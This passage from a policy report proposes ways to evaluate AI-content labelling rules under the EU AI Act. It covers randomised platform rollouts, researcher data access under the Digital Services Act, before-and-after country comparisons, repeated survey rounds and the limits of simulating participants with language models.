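A third group could see a meaningless icon the same size as the label. Kelly and colleagues suggest a similar placeholder for people in AI trials who don't get the AI, so that both groups use the same interface. In a label experiment, the icon would help separate the effect of learning about AI from the effect of seeing something extra. Including this group in two or three countries would probably be enough.

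### A randomised rollout on a platform

A randomised rollout would show how labels affect people using their own feeds for months. Article 50 doesn't require private individuals to label what they post, so a platform that adds labels to their AI images could show them to a random half of its users first. Its lawyers would have to check that no other duty already requires those labels.

The platform would record each time a labelled post appeared and, in the group without labels, each time a post appeared that would otherwise have been labelled. Its ranking software would not use the labels, so that both groups saw similar posts. A few randomly chosen users in each group would answer one or two questions about a post they had just seen, to help researchers interpret any fall in sharing.

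Users also influence one another. Someone who isn't shown labels may still learn that a picture is AI-made from a comment by someone who is. Randomising whole regions would limit this, but it would make the estimates much less precise. Suppose a platform has two million users in 200 regions, and 2% of users share an AI-made post each month. If it randomised individuals, it could detect a relative drop of about 3% with 80% power. If it randomised regions, and people in the same region were even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.001), it could detect only drops of about 9% or more, so it would probably miss an effect like the 7 to 8% fall in likes on TikTok.

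The software would cost a large platform little, since platforms test new features all the time. It would be harder to get a platform to agree to a test and to publish a result it may not like. The trial on Zhihu is a small test of this kind. A regulator might also obtain a test through a settlement. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that large platforms under investigation in the EU can avoid a fine by making binding commitments, although nobody appears to have used such a commitment to secure a label experiment.

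### What data researchers can get

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to platform data but does not let them make a platform run an experiment. This right covers only designated services with more than about 45 million EU users. According to Peers, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were designated in August 2026, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine.

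Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that isn't public. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides, which for most large platforms means Ireland's. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them concerning AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had obtained any data by then. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that regulators had still approved none of the applications, as summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

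The conditions are demanding. Researchers must study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections, show that they can't get the data elsewhere, meet security standards, and apply separately for each platform. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their request for TikTok data failed five of seven conditions after about 80 working days. They couldn't prove they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

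Researchers may be able to get platform data for studies of labels, because access also covers research on whether platforms' measures against these risks work, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by the Croatian regulator HAKOM. The most useful data would be the results of platforms' own label tests. Bruns writes that researchers asked for data from such internal tests when the EU was drafting the access rules.

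Public data, such as posts and like counts, is easier to get, but access varies by platform. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three quarters. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for improving access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). Public data can show how engagement changed after a label appeared, but not who saw the label or how they interpreted it.

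### Before and after a duty begins

When researchers can't randomise a label, Kelly and colleagues recommend using the strongest alternative design and openly discussing its assumptions. One option is difference-in-differences, which the Kickstarter study used. It would estimate the effect of a labelling duty in practice, where compliance is patchy, which an experiment with perfect labels can't do.

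Austria and German-speaking Switzerland would make a reasonable pair, since they share a language and many platforms, but only Austria is in the EU. Researchers would survey people in both places before and after the duty began. If the share of people who could tell which images in their feeds were AI-made rose from 50% to 58% in Austria and from 51% to 55% in Switzerland, the estimated effect would be 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points.

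Comparing Austria with Switzerland before and after the labelling rules start would take many interviews. Even with 3,000 people in each country in each period, or 12,000 interviews, the smallest effect researchers could detect with 80% power would be about five percentage points. The main weakness, which more interviews can't fix, is that something else may happen in only one of the countries. For example, a deepfake scandal before an Austrian election could produce the whole difference. Using several pairs of places and several surveys before the start date would make that less likely. Companies may also label content everywhere to keep things simple, which would affect Switzerland too and make the estimate too small.

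Article 50's visible labelling duties began across the EU on the same day in August 2026, so the "before" figures would have to come from old surveys or platform records. The Commission could still use the method if it revises the icon, as long as it collects the first round of data before announcing the change.

### Repeating the experiment as AI spreads

The large label experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and regulators need to know whether their results are going out of date. Researchers could repeat the same experiment every six months with new participants, randomly assigned within each round. Each round would give a new estimate of the label effect, and the trend across rounds would show whether the effect is changing.

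If the label effect halved from 0.2 to 0.1 standard deviations, two rounds of about 6,300 people each could detect the change with 80% power. Six rounds would show whether the decline was steady or sudden, but each would need about 4,500 people to detect the same change if it were steady. Paying participants in the six-round design at Ofcom's rate would cost roughly £11,000 a year.

Each round should also mix the original posts with new ones, because an AI image from 2023 may look obviously fake in 2028, and people would then learn nothing new from a label on it. If the label effect falls for both old and new posts, people's reactions have probably changed, but if it falls only for the old ones, those images have probably just become easier to recognise as fake.

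A falling trend wouldn't show that familiarity caused the fall, since people who use AI more also differ in other ways. Researchers could test this in every round by first giving a random half of participants a short explanation of AI, as Wang and colleagues did. A growing share of AI-written survey answers could also create a false trend, so at least some participants should come from a panel that recruits by post.

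Comparing rounds also requires a record of which AI made the content. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to report the exact model, version, prompts and settings, and to keep the version fixed during a study. For posts, saving the finished files solves most of the problem. The version matters more in an experiment on telling people they are talking to a chatbot, because the company may update the chatbot without notice. If one group takes part after the other, an update could look like an effect of the disclosure. Running both groups at the same time keeps the comparison fair because an update affects them equally, though the result would then describe a mixture of two versions.

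### Simulated participants

Language models can answer a questionnaire in the role of invented people, at almost no cost. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) used this in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* to find faults in studies before real people took part. Their tool creates 50 characters with different ages, jobs and backgrounds. A model answers each question as each character and writes out its reasoning, and a second model looks for signs that people would understand the question differently.

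They tried it on a survey about AI misinformation that included a labelling experiment. One question asked how often people had come across AI content in the past 30 days. The reasoning was that characters who knew little about AI might not recognise it, while those who knew more would spot it often. The question therefore measured people's confidence in detecting AI as well as how much they had seen. Ofcom's figure for how many people have seen an AI label has a similar problem.

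The tool found 82 faults in the survey's questions, while a language model that only read the questionnaire found 34. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3. The tool's criticisms averaged 2.44 and the questionnaire-only model's averaged 2.31, so the tool's main advantage was that it found more faults. Comments from a pilot with six paid participants averaged 1.53. The tool used a newer model than the questionnaire-only reading did, which may explain part of its advantage. It also tends to exaggerate how serious faults are, since 12 researchers who tried it on their own studies lowered its severity ratings four times as often as they raised them.

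For a ten-country experiment, simulation could catch missing answer options or a translation of "modified" that sounds like an accusation. It can't measure whether people notice an icon, because the model receives the icon as part of its input. It also can't measure the size of a label's effect. Hazra and colleagues don't offer simulation as a replacement for people, and they cite evidence that simulated answers can have the wrong spread even when the averages look plausible. Researchers working in India and Ethiopia also found some of the simulated characters unconvincing, and one described them as a "1980s archetype", so a model might portray rural Romanians just as badly.

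Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how easily researchers can get whatever result they want from experiments on language models. She tested whether the models are swayed by an irrelevant number they have just seen, a well-known human bias, in 2,430 versions of the experiment that varied the model, the prompt and other choices. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each version costs pennies and takes seconds to run, so a team can try hundreds and publish one. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model version, settings and full prompts, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This would make a simulated label experiment easier to check, but the experiment would still test a language model rather than people.

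### Who has to evaluate the rules

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to change the list of AI systems with transparency duties under Article 50. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether people notice labels, understand them or judge content better because of them. The Chinese, Californian and New York rules don't appear to include even a periodic review of which systems they cover.

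The DSA comes closer to regular evaluation. The largest platforms must publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with reports by outside auditors (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The Commission could ask platforms that label AI content to include the results of their own label tests. It could also start the ten-country experiment in 2027, early enough to use the results in the 2028 report.
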